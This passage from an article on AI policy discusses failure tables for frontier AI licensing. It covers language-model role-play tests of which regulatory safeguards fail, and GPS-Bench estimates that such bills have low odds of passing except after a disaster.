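The system also picked the best of three policies in each of 15 sets, and in 14 its choice matched that of a panel of experts, all simulated by language models. The researchers say the result's central limitation is that nobody has yet compared the system with human judgement.

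In one small test, language models played a developer, a regulator and a third party in seven scenarios, without knowing which safeguard the researchers expected to fail. That safeguard failed in four scenarios, or five when a different model read the transcripts, and the researchers accept that chance could explain either figure. The mismatches are more informative, because the players tended to exploit the earliest weak point, whereas the researchers had recorded the last safeguard to break. Analysts filling in a failure table may disagree in the same way, with one listing the first opportunity for evasion and another the last missed chance to stop the harm.

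### The bill that does not pass

All four licensing rows in the 2024 table assumed that the law existed. A failure table for an enacted law cannot include its rejection by legislators, which is what has happened so far to frontier licensing in the United States.

*GPS-Bench* estimates how likely such a law is by having language models play politicians, voters, companies and security agencies. In ordinary conditions, the models gave a licence for frontier training in 2028 an 8 per cent chance of adoption, though another part of the work puts a frontier licence at 4 per cent. A duty to report training runs had an 18 per cent chance. In a scenario with an attack on a power grid, the chances of the licence and the reporting duty both rose to 82 per cent. According to the paper, the order of these figures matters more than their exact values. The method correctly predicted 37 of 48 real decisions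 from 2023 to 2025, but it did worse on the hard ones, and the models may have remembered some of the outcomes.

The low estimate matters to anyone using a failure table to improve a bill, because most of the actions in the 2024 table would add a cost or a duty, and each might make the bill harder to pass. The researchers account for this by multiplying a measure's chance of adoption by its effectiveness, which they score as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. A licence gets 0.08 × 0.8, or about 0.06, and voluntary commitments get 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17. This method has much the same weakness as the RPN, because the result depends on effectiveness scores that nobody has measured. It also rates voluntary commitments, which companies can ignore, nearly three times as high as a licence.

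The jump from 8 to 82 per cent suggests a different use for the table. If a strong law becomes possible only after a disaster, its drafters will have little time to look for faults. After the incidents of summer 2026, California's experts had two months to produce their recommendations. A team could instead draft a licensing bill and analyse its failures years before a disaster, leaving time for a second team to repeat the work.
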